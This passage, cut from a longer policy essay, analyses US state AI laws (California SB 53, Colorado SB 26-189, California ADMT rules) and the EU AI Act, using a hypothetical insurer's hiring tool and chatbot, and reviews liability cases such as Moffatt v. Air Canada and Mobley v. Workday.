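That history explains how the split came about. Whether it is a good idea is another matter. The defences of a separate law on catastrophic risk add up to roughly this argument:

1. Nobody can compensate for a catastrophe afterwards, so the law has to act beforehand.
2. Only a few developers can cause one.
3. Everyday harm is visible, and existing law can reach it.
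4. Narrow laws pass and survive, while broad ones fail.
5. So states should deal with catastrophic risk in a law of its own, aimed at those few developers.

The point about compensation is the most convincing. If the insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a policy covers $30,000 of flood damage, the insurer can pay, and the prospect of paying gives it a reason to test the chatbot first. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Once the damage exceeds everything a developer owns, further damage costs it nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent against the largest harms.

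Some everyday harms, like catastrophes, cannot be undone with money, but liability can still deter them. The New Republic describes the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, and whose family is suing OpenAI. Damages cannot make up for his death, but OpenAI can pay them, and the prospect of more such suits gives it a reason to change the product, a deterrent that fails in a catastrophe.

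This reasoning is a problem for defenders of SB 53 because it supports a much stronger law. If the state must act before harm occurs, it is odd to leave the safeguards mostly to the developer. SB 1047 would have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk. Wiener had already made some concessions on that bill by August 2024, when GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported amendments that let the attorney general sue only after harm had occurred or when a threat to public safety was imminent.

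Few developers can cause a catastrophe for now, at least with the most capable models, because those models are so expensive to train. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller models may become as dangerous. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, which broadly approves of SB 53, reports that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take half as many in 16 months and a quarter as many in 32. Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the threshold suggests that the problem already exists.

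A defender can reply that this discredits the threshold but not the claim about developers, since Anthropic is still one of a handful of companies at the frontier. The New York and Michigan bills that Phillips-Robins and Singer compared in 2025 avoided the problem by covering developers that had spent at least $100 million in total on training, although Michigan's also required at least $5 million of spending on a single model. Such a test would still cover the leading companies as they became more efficient. But it would miss a small company that cheaply reached today's dangerous capabilities three years from now, so the claim gets weaker as costs fall.

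Some everyday harms are easier to see than others. The victim of a deepfake can see it, and a customer whose insurer refuses a claim can compare the refusal with what the chatbot said. In such cases, existing law often needs only a small change. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) describes a Utah act confirming that fraud committed with AI is still fraud, and a California act, AB 316, that stops defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

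A rejected job applicant sees only one rejection, not the pattern in the employer's records that would show discrimination, and an applicant who sues still has to prove the case. This is a serious objection, but it doesn't justify extending SB 53 to hiring. The developer can't see who got the job either, so the law would be asking the company least able to detect bias to do it. The objection instead supports a law for deployers and integrators, which states have found very hard to pass. MultiState found that none of the broad algorithmic discrimination bills of 2025 became law. Virginia's governor vetoed the one that came closest, and Colorado delayed the law it already had.

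Those failures are also the best evidence for the claim that narrow laws do better. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act also supports this claim, since it lost many of its duties on private companies before it passed. But SB 1047 was about as narrow in subject as SB 53, and Newsom still vetoed it. In SB 53, Wiener kept nearly the same subject but dropped the liability for catastrophic harm, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. Light duties probably helped SB 53 more than its narrow subject did.

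Legislatures have also passed many narrow laws on everyday harm, one product or profession at a time, so narrowness isn't an advantage unique to laws on catastrophic risk. And it is too early to say that narrow laws survive. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and The New Republic reports that a draft of President Trump's executive order on state AI laws singled it out as "burdensome".

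### Small harms that interact

In the argument for separate laws, a catastrophe is one sudden event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity cannot recover. The alternative is the accumulative view, in which smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until it collapses from a shock it would once have absorbed.

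Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and mass surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The harms reinforce one another. For example, when citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it.

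Accumulation in Kasirzadeh's sense requires harms to interact and to leave society less able to cope with the next one. Many small losses adding up to a large total would not be enough. For example, a biased hiring tool could cost applicants a combined $1 billion in pay without any institution collapsing.

The frontier safety laws cannot address such a process because they define catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, likewise reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for a single decisive event, rather than a combination of events whose total effect is bad. If the accumulative view is right, a state agency could handle every incident report perfectly and still miss the cumulative danger.

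The argument against basing law on this view is that it rests on a collapse scenario whose likelihood Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie and accepts that not all social risks have existential implications, and a legislator cannot tell from the paper whether the risks from biased hiring tools do. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest claim that harms from present AI systems can make other existential risks worse, but it also proposes mechanisms and leaves estimates of likelihood to later research.

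Kasirzadeh's comparison with climate change suggests counting everyday AI harms across many incidents to see whether they are growing or starting to compound. No single emission matters much, and governments began to measure and limit total emissions without knowing exactly where the tipping points were. The adverse event reporting in the California Report could do much of this tracking for AI without stretching the definition of a catastrophe.

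### Whether catastrophe crowds out the present

Critics often argue that the focus on catastrophic risk is itself harmful. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes in order to dispute it. Applied to legislation, the argument is that attention is limited, warnings of catastrophe draw some of it away from present harm, and lawmakers act on what gets attention. On this view, campaigns for frontier safety laws leave people less protected from the harm AI already does.

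Legislatures have limited attention, but they can attend to more than critics sometimes suppose. According to Wiener's letter, California's legislature began its 2024 session with more than 50 AI bills and was still considering about 30 in August. The critics' best reply is that other resources are scarcer than legislative time. Advocacy groups have small staffs, and a governor may be willing to defy the industry only once a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, lists the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention among its open questions.

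Attention does less to turn a bill into law than it seems to. The veto of SB 1047 "received all the attention", the lawyer Tony Samp told Roll Call, while the 17 other AI bills became law. Publicity attracts a bill's opponents as well as its supporters. A critic can fairly reply that a problem nobody notices will not get a bill at all.

Most of the research concerns whether talk of catastrophe displaces concern about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether each supposed effect occurs, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it then distracts anyone. Critics say, for example, that such talk increases hype and investment. The paper's simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased investment in AI, which made more people worry about existential risk.

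Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public. They ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000, 3,000 and 4,800 participants. All were American except for 1,500 British participants in the second study. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. They assigned participants to read five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

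The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In every group in the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

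In the second study, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study, which was larger and partly meant to replicate the earlier ones, found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which chance could easily explain. A small distraction effect is still possible, but the evidence for it is weak.

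The experiments are weaker evidence about legislatures. Five headlines are a weak influence compared with years of lobbying, and participants could worry about every risk at once, while a legislator with one staff member for technology has to choose which risks to work on. The headlines also concerned existential risk, which is far more extreme than the $1 billion incident in SB 53.

Counts of enacted laws are a more direct test, though a rough one. The 2025 figures below for deepfakes and discrimination come from MultiState. The rest come from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, by Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs a technology policy centre at New York University.

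| Subject of state law | Enacted in 2025 | Enacted in 2026, to July 1 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws of all kinds | 159 | 109 |
| Frontier safety | 2 (California, New York) | None, but Illinois's bill had passed and became law in July |
| Deepfakes | 65 by late November | No separate count |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| Broad algorithmic discrimination | None | Colorado cut back its existing law |

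California has spent the most effort on frontier safety laws, and in 2025 it also passed the most AI laws that put duties on private developers or deployers. MultiState lists 26 such laws from that year. California passed eight of them, twice as many as Texas, which came next. Apart from SB 53, California's laws dealt with matters such as companion chatbots, AI that poses as a licensed health professional, pricing algorithms and deepfake pornography. This is evidence against the idea that frontier safety laws crowd out others, since that effect should be clearest in California.

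These totals depend heavily on which laws each source includes. MultiState's 136 AI laws for 2025 include study groups and rules for government agencies. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*, which covers laws that affect private developers and deployers, found only 27 from 2023 through 2025. No count can show what legislators would have passed if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. A critic could argue that they would have passed broad discrimination laws.

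Some state protections against everyday harm did fail or weaken, but frontier safety laws are an unlikely cause. Neither Virginia nor Colorado had a frontier safety law when Virginia's governor vetoed a discrimination bill and Colorado's legislature weakened its own law. Babwah Brennen suggests that federal pressure influenced what states chose to regulate. In a December 2025 order, Trump threatened to sue states over burdensome AI laws but said that the federal government should not displace state rules on child safety. In 2026, both Republican and Democratic states turned to chatbots and children. Babwah Brennen adds that child safety would probably have attracted attention anyway.

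## What a deployer must know about a system, and who must tell it

Colorado cut back its law on automated decisions in 2026, but the new version still helps the insurer's lawyer more with the hiring tool than SB 53 does. SB 53 requires a developer to publish facts about its model on a website. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require the supplier of a decision-making tool to give documents to each company that uses it.

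### What an SB 53 report would tell the insurer

According to the text in AGORA, the transparency report that accompanies each new or substantially modified frontier model has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer also summarises its catastrophic risk assessments, gives their results, states to what extent outside evaluators took part, and describes what else it did to follow its safety framework.

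Suppose the developer of the model inside the hiring tool publishes exactly those eleven items. The insurer's lawyer might learn that the model handles forty languages, that the developer intends it for writing, programming and analysis, and that outside specialists helped test whether it could assist with a biological weapon. The restrictions would be the most useful item, because if they forbid automated hiring decisions, the vendor may be breaking its agreement with the developer, which the lawyer would want to know before signing. Nothing else on the list would help the lawyer find out whether the tool marks down applicants over fifty.

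Developers may include the report in a system card, a longer document about a model's tests and behaviour. The card can cover much more than SB 53 requires, and the law encourages this extra disclosure. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what they removed and why.

The table compares the report with what the insurer needs to know and with the documentation that suppliers will have to provide under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

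| What the insurer needs | SB 53 transparency report | Colorado documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable uses | Intended uses and general restrictions | Intended uses, and known harmful or inappropriate ones |
| Limits | Nothing on accuracy in ordinary use | Known limitations and risks, and when not to use the tool |
| Training data | Nothing | Categories of data, to the extent known |
| Error rates by age, sex or race | Nothing | Nothing, unless they reveal a known limitation or risk |
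| Version changes | A new public report if the modification is substantial | Notice of material updates to each deployer |
| Human review | Nothing | Instructions for use, monitoring and review |
| Reasons for a rejection | Nothing | Information the deployer reasonably needs for its notices to applicants |
| Catastrophic risk | Summaries of assessments and results, from large developers | Nothing specific |

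The row on error rates matters most for the hiring tool, and the insurer would struggle to fill it in alone. Suppose the tool normally passes 40% of applicants, and four of the fifteen older applicants for one vacancy pass. An unbiased tool would produce a result that low about one time in five. A vendor that pools scores from many employers could distinguish bias from chance much sooner.

The two laws also treat updates differently. Under SB 53, the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, and the developer only has to post that report online. A modest update could therefore change thousands of applicants' scores without anyone telling the insurer. Colorado requires the developer to alert each deployer directly about any update that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect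 the tool's outputs or performance. The developer can put the details in public release notes.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* rates SB 53's provisions on training data and explainability as absent. The rating is fair, but it holds the law to a harsh standard, since there is little reason for a law about catastrophic risk to cover explanations for job applicants.

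### The duties Colorado dropped

Colorado passed its original AI Act in May 2024, but the Act never took effect. Bowen (2026), a lawyer in a financial services practice, explains that it would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact every year and within 90 days of a substantial modification. Developers and deployers would also have had to report discrimination risks to the attorney general and publish summaries of their high-risk systems.

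Financial companies objected that the Act's definitions were too broad, that it overlapped with federal law and that some of the assessments and disclosures were impractical. The developer xAI challenged the Act in court. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the whole Act with a law that the law firm Davis Polk calls "decidedly narrower". The new law omits all the duties above.

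Job applicants lose most from the removal of the impact assessment, which would have made somebody look for bias. SB 26-189 requires the vendor to disclose only *known* limitations and risks. A vendor that has never compared scores by age knows of no problem with age, so its documentation can omit age and still be truthful. The legislature wrote a stricter test for updates, where the developer is responsible for what it "reasonably should know".

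A defender of the new law can answer that yearly assessments cost money whether or not anyone acts on them, and that discrimination law already gives employers and vendors a reason to test. SB 26-189 strengthens that reason by letting courts divide fault for discrimination between them. But a company that tests its tool and finds bias creates evidence against itself, so a cautious company may prefer not to test, which the 2024 Act would not have allowed.

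### One application under the Colorado law

Suppose a 56-year-old woman in Denver applies for a job at the insurer in February 2027. The tool scores her application 41 out of 100. The recruiters don't read applications that score below 60, so she receives a rejection.

SB 26-189 applies when a tool "materially influences" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A score that determines whether anyone opens the application easily qualifies. The law treats insurers that are subject to Colorado's separate rules on insurance algorithms as compliant in the practice of insurance, but it expressly covers their hiring.

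The insurer has to notify applicants that it uses the tool before the tool influences a decision. A prominent public notice near the application form is enough. After the rejection, the insurer has 30 days to send the applicant:

- a plain description of the decision and the tool's part in it;
- simple instructions for finding out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used;
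- an explanation of her rights to correction and human review.

Every applicant whom the tool helps to reject must receive this, even without asking. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), the August draft of the rules under the act, gives an example in which an employer uses a tool to pick 10 of 87 applicants to interview, and the other 77 all get notices.

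If the vendor withholds information the insurer needs for these notices, it must tell the insurer that it is doing so. The insurer may then leave out facts such as the version number, which it must include only to the extent that the vendor supplies them. The statute makes no such exception for the description of the tool's role.

The August draft would have made it even riskier for a deployer not to understand its system. It required specific principal reasons, so "your credit score and length of employment" would have passed but "our internal standards" would not. A deployer that couldn't accurately explain those reasons would have broken the law. The insurer would therefore have had a strong motive to avoid tools it couldn't explain, though it might not have been able to tell whether an explanation written by the vendor's software was accurate or only plausible.

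The applicant can then ask for her data and correct factual errors in it. If the tool misread the dates of her last job, the insurer has to fix them. She cannot demand that the insurer correct her score of 41, because the law excludes opinions, predictions and scores from correction.

She can also request human review, which the insurer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the available primary evidence, such as the application itself, rather than simply default to the score. The reviewer must also understand the tool's intended use, its material limitations, the kinds of information it uses and the main factors behind the score. Most of that knowledge has to come from the vendor, so the review will be weak if the vendor provides little information.

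Even a careful review may miss age bias. A reviewer who sees that an applicant has twenty years of relevant experience can reverse the decision, but can't tell from one file that the tool gives low scores to older applicants in general. In one example in the August draft, a shop rejects a customer's credit card application, and the review can stop once the reviewer finds that the software worked properly and the customer's credit score was too low. A hiring tool that worked as designed could pass the same check even if its design put older people at a disadvantage.

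If the insurer ignores these duties, only the attorney general can enforce them. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, unless the violation is knowing or repeated or cannot be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The law gives the applicant no new right to sue, but she keeps her existing claims under discrimination law, and the notice may be the first sign that she has such a claim.

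### Suppliers that don't have to inform anyone

The vendor counts as a developer under Colorado's law because it sells a tool for scoring job applicants. The company that trained the model knows the most about the training data, but it probably doesn't count as a developer.

Colorado's definition includes the maker of a component only if the maker designed, marketed, configured or contracted for it to form part of a system that influences consequential decisions, or did something similar. A general-purpose model usually has no such purpose. Even a component maker that meets the definition is exempt if the vendor builds the component into the tool without the maker's "actual knowledge", and a strong suspicion doesn't count as knowledge. This gives model developers a reason to avoid asking customers much about how they use the models.

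The vendor could remove that excuse by writing to the developer and describing the tool. Even then, the developer would be responsible only if its model was also meant for this kind of use in one of the ways the law lists. A contract that names hiring as a permitted use would make the case that it was much stronger. The insurer's lawyer can ask the vendor whether its agreement with the developer mentions hiring.

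The August draft created a category of "midstream developers", a term that does not appear in the statute, to move information down the supply chain. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, describes the draft as extending obligations to these developers. A midstream developer builds someone else's covered technology into its own covered product. It would have to make reasonable efforts to get the legally required documentation from the original developer and pass it on. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other companies' language models, much like the insurer's vendor.

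But a model developer outside the statutory definition doesn't have to write any such documentation, so the vendor could ask for it, receive nothing and still have made every reasonable effort. The insurer would then have only the vendor's own file and whatever the developer has published, such as its SB 53 report.

The other exclusion covers general chatbots. A system that answers people's questions in ordinary language is not ADMT if it is not contracted, marketed, configured or intended for consequential decisions and its use policy prohibits using it for them. The insurer's customer chatbot should qualify if the insurer writes such a use policy, since the chatbot explains insurance policies and decides nothing. The hiring tool does not qualify because the vendor sells it for hiring.

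The case is harder if a recruiter skips the vendor's tool, pastes fifty applications into a general chatbot and asks for the best ten. The chatbot's maker forbids this use and has never advertised the chatbot for it. Whether the exclusion still applies depends on whose intention counts, because the law refers to technology "intended by a person" to be used in a consequential decision. The insurer is a deployer and must give the applicants notices if the recruiter's intention counts, but not if only the maker's does.

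The first reading seems better, since under the second an employer would benefit from using the wrong tool. Under either reading, the chatbot's maker does not have to give the insurer documentation, because that duty covers only technology marketed, sold, configured or contracted for such decisions.

### The attorney general's rules and their critics

SB 26-189 required the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. The office published its draft on August 11 and set the public hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the office adopted the final rules on November 19, 43 days before the law takes effect. The office revised and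 renumbered the rules before adopting them, so the insurer's lawyer will have to check the August requirements against the final text.

Under one adopted rule, the state will presume that a score or ranking materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this, but according to Staney it needs evidence that the recruiter consulted other material, had enough time to consider it and was free to overrule the score. The insurer would have no such evidence for applicants whose files nobody opened. Arguing that nobody reviewed their scores either wouldn't help, because the statute itself treats ranking as a way of affecting the outcome.

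Commenting for the US Chamber of Commerce on an October draft, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained recruiter may reach the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons, and the employer would still have to prove that those reasons were independent. This objection is reasonable for an employer whose recruiters read every application before they see a score, but much weaker for the insurer, whose recruiters use the score to decide which applications to read. The October draft also let employers rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review.

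The technology trade association CCIA (2026) had complained in July about the statute's underlying test because "non-de minimis" influence is a much lower bar than California's.

Crenshaw also objected to naming every source of personal data, including the companies a data broker buys from. The statute requires disclosure of "types, categories, and sources", and Crenshaw argued that it would not need to mention categories if it meant every source by name. The same words can also be read to require naming each source, since disclosing a category of sources does not disclose the sources themselves. The practical objection is better, because the insurer can name its own application form but may have no way of finding out where a vendor's data broker got an employment history.

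The October draft would also have given applicants their scores on request, and the Chamber warned that people could use the scores to figure out how a model works. This risk seems more serious for fraud detection than for hiring, where a rejected applicant who sees only a score of 41 learns very little about the model.

The timing is harder to defend, because an employer that has to train reviewers and renegotiate vendor contracts could easily need longer than six weeks. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups raised the short deadline at the October hearing, along with possible conflicts with existing laws. The attorney general's office had replied that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but that statement doesn't bind a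 later attorney general.

Consumer advocates thought the draft rules were too lenient. In joint comments, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called the rules a positive step but identified provisions that deployers could use to evade responsibility. EPIC's Kara Williams told the hearing that many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility".

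Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, made a more specific request in a comment published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill wanted reasons specific to each decision and records of what the human reviewer had actually considered. The reasons would help an applicant decide what to challenge. The records would make it easier to catch an employer whose reviewers approve every score. Without them, the attorney general could establish this only by questioning the reviewers.

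### The hiring tool under California's rules

California's regulations on ADMT also take effect on January 1, 2027. They fall under the state's consumer privacy law, so they cover only businesses that have more than roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. An insurer with 2,000 staff should meet at least one of those conditions. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that Colorado has no size threshold.

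California's rules cover fewer tools because they apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The insurer's recruiters may well meet that test for applications they read, but they can't meet it for those they never reach. The rules could therefore cover the tool's use for an applicant who scores 41 but not for one who scores 85.

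Where the rules apply, applicants learn more in advance than they would in Colorado. Before or when it collects their information, the insurer must tell them how the tool works, what kinds of personal information affect the output, what role humans play, and what happens if they opt out. Applicants can later ask how the tool processed their information and how the insurer used the result. A business must also let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

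In hiring, the insurer doesn't have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. To rely on this exception safely, the insurer needs the comparison by age, which neither SB 53 nor Colorado requires anyone to make. It could require the vendor to provide that comparison as a condition of buying the tool. California's rules on privacy risk assessments also require a covered business that supplies ADMT for significant decisions to give its customer any facts it has that the customer needs for its own assessment.

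### What model providers in the EU must hand over

The European Union's AI Act covers the part of the supply chain that Colorado mostly leaves out. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, whether or not the provider knows what its customers are building. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

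Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents of this documentation, including the tasks the model is intended for, the kinds of systems it can go into, its use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, and the technical means needed to integrate it. Where applicable, the provider must also describe the data it used for training, testing and validation, including its type, its source and how the provider selected and cleaned it. Providers must keep the documentation up to date. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models.

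This documentation goes to the vendor, and the insurer has no right to it under Article 53. But a vendor that also sells in Europe may already have it, subject to any confidentiality terms the provider sets, and the insurer can ask for the relevant parts when it negotiates the contract. The section on data could help explain why a model favours certain careers or ways of writing. It probably won't contain pass rates by age, since the model's provider never sees the vendor's scoring scheme. Under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, the supplier of the finished system must give deployers instructions that describe, when appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups of people on whom they will use it.

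## Who pays when a deployed system causes harm

From January 2027, a rejected applicant in Denver will get a notice about the hiring tool's part in the decision, but the notice doesn't provide compensation. For that, she and a customer misled by the chatbot each need a body of law that covers their kind of loss. That law largely determines which company they can sue and what they have to prove.

| Route | Usual defendant | What the claimant must prove |
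|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Any company whose carelessness contributed | The company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates |
| Negligent misrepresentation | The company whose chatbot gave the answer | The company owed a duty of care and was careless, the answer was wrong or misleading, and the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so |
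| Product liability | The maker or seller | A defect in the product's design, manufacture or warnings caused an injury or damaged property |
| Discrimination law | The employer, and sometimes its vendor | Someone treated the claimant worse because of a protected trait, or a practice disproportionately harmed a protected group |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | That party broke a promise, and the breach caused a loss |

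Negligence covers the widest range of conduct, but it requires establishing what a careful company would have done. *Companies may be held liable when AI harms their clients and customers* (Webber and Newkirk, 2026) points out that AI errors are often hard to detect without independent verification. This weakens the defense of a company that never checked its system and strengthens the defense of one that checked thoroughly but still missed the error.

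Product liability can spare the claimant from proving carelessness for some defects. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the suicide of a 14-year-old user proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. Product liability offers little help to the insurer's applicants and customers, because in most states it doesn't compensate a purely financial loss such as a missed salary.

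### When a chatbot gives a customer the wrong answer

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed a flight after a grandmother's death and asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the discount after travelling. Another page of the airline's website contradicted this, and Air Canada refused to refund the fare difference. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, according to *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024).

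Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". Its better argument was that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. The insurer will be tempted to make that second argument too, since it can always point to the policy document.

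Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal scholars, described the famous decision as low-level and rather superficial in its analysis. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, notes that the airline told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so the case didn't test the defence that a company had trained and checked its system carefully and an error occurred anyway. Air Canada also doesn't seem to have relied on a disclaimer in its website terms. According to a report that Sookman cites, the airline hadn't used AI to build the chatbot.

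*Moffatt* mostly applies older law about computers, some of which comes from insurance cases. In 1972 a US federal appeals court held State Farm to a policy renewal that the company's computer had generated.

A German court has since reached a similar result in a case that certainly involved AI. On June 9, 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google both built and ran the system, so the case gives little guidance on how to divide liability between a developer and a deployer.

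Suppose the insurer's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her home policy covers floods, and a flood does $30,000 of damage. If she asked before the flood and would otherwise have bought separate cover for $800, relying on the answer cost her $29,200. If she asked afterwards, the answer cost her nothing, because she had no flood cover either way.

The insurer would also invoke the rule in most American states that an insurer's mistaken statements cannot extend a policy to risks the policy excludes. The rule blocks a claim on the policy itself, with some exceptions, but not necessarily one for misrepresentation. The customer would have little chance against the model's developer, which never dealt with her. The insurer could try to recover from the developer under their contract, but the terms for rented models commonly disclaim any guarantee of accuracy.

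### When a hiring tool rejects older applicants

Most claims over hiring software allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The leading case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and was rejected every time. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

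Workday replied that it only sells software. Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers, which they define to include an employer's agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to it something they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She drew no distinction between rejections made by a person and those made by a program.

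In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who don't know it does this. Because the employers didn't intend to discriminate, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination unless the vendor can be liable as their agent. This is a persuasive reason to let applicants sue vendors. Employers are still responsible for vetting tools that others supply, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

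The 2024 ruling decided only that Workday could be liable if Mobley's allegations were true. To win the age claim, the applicants must show a significant disparity, identify the practice responsible, and prove that it caused the disparity. In 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could opt in to the suit, and more than 15,000 did (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The potential number is far larger, since court filings reported by Sellers say about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through Workday's software.

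In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California law by people who applied for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software penalises applicants for indirect signs of disability, such as employment gaps.

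On November 10 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and deny class status to the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

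Workday's strongest argument is the comparison between employers, because a feature that makes no difference to who gets rejected can't have caused the disparity. But the plaintiffs' declarations are a poor way to measure whether it made a difference. A useful test would compare pass rates by age with the feature on and off. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't do this because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't contain ages. Workday has bias-testing data, but according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Lin ruled in June that attorney-client privilege protects it. A vendor that tests under its lawyers' direction may therefore learn about a bias without having to give the evidence to the people it harmed, which weakens the worry that testing only creates evidence against the company.

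Where an applicant lives also matters. The federal appeals courts covering Illinois and Florida have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. Lin allowed such claims, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately. An older applicant whom the insurer rejects in Chicago would have to rely on Illinois law, which since January 2026 has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect.

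Since October 1, employers in Connecticut have been barred from defending against discrimination claims by blaming AI. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. Colorado will have much the same rule from January.

### How Colorado divides an award

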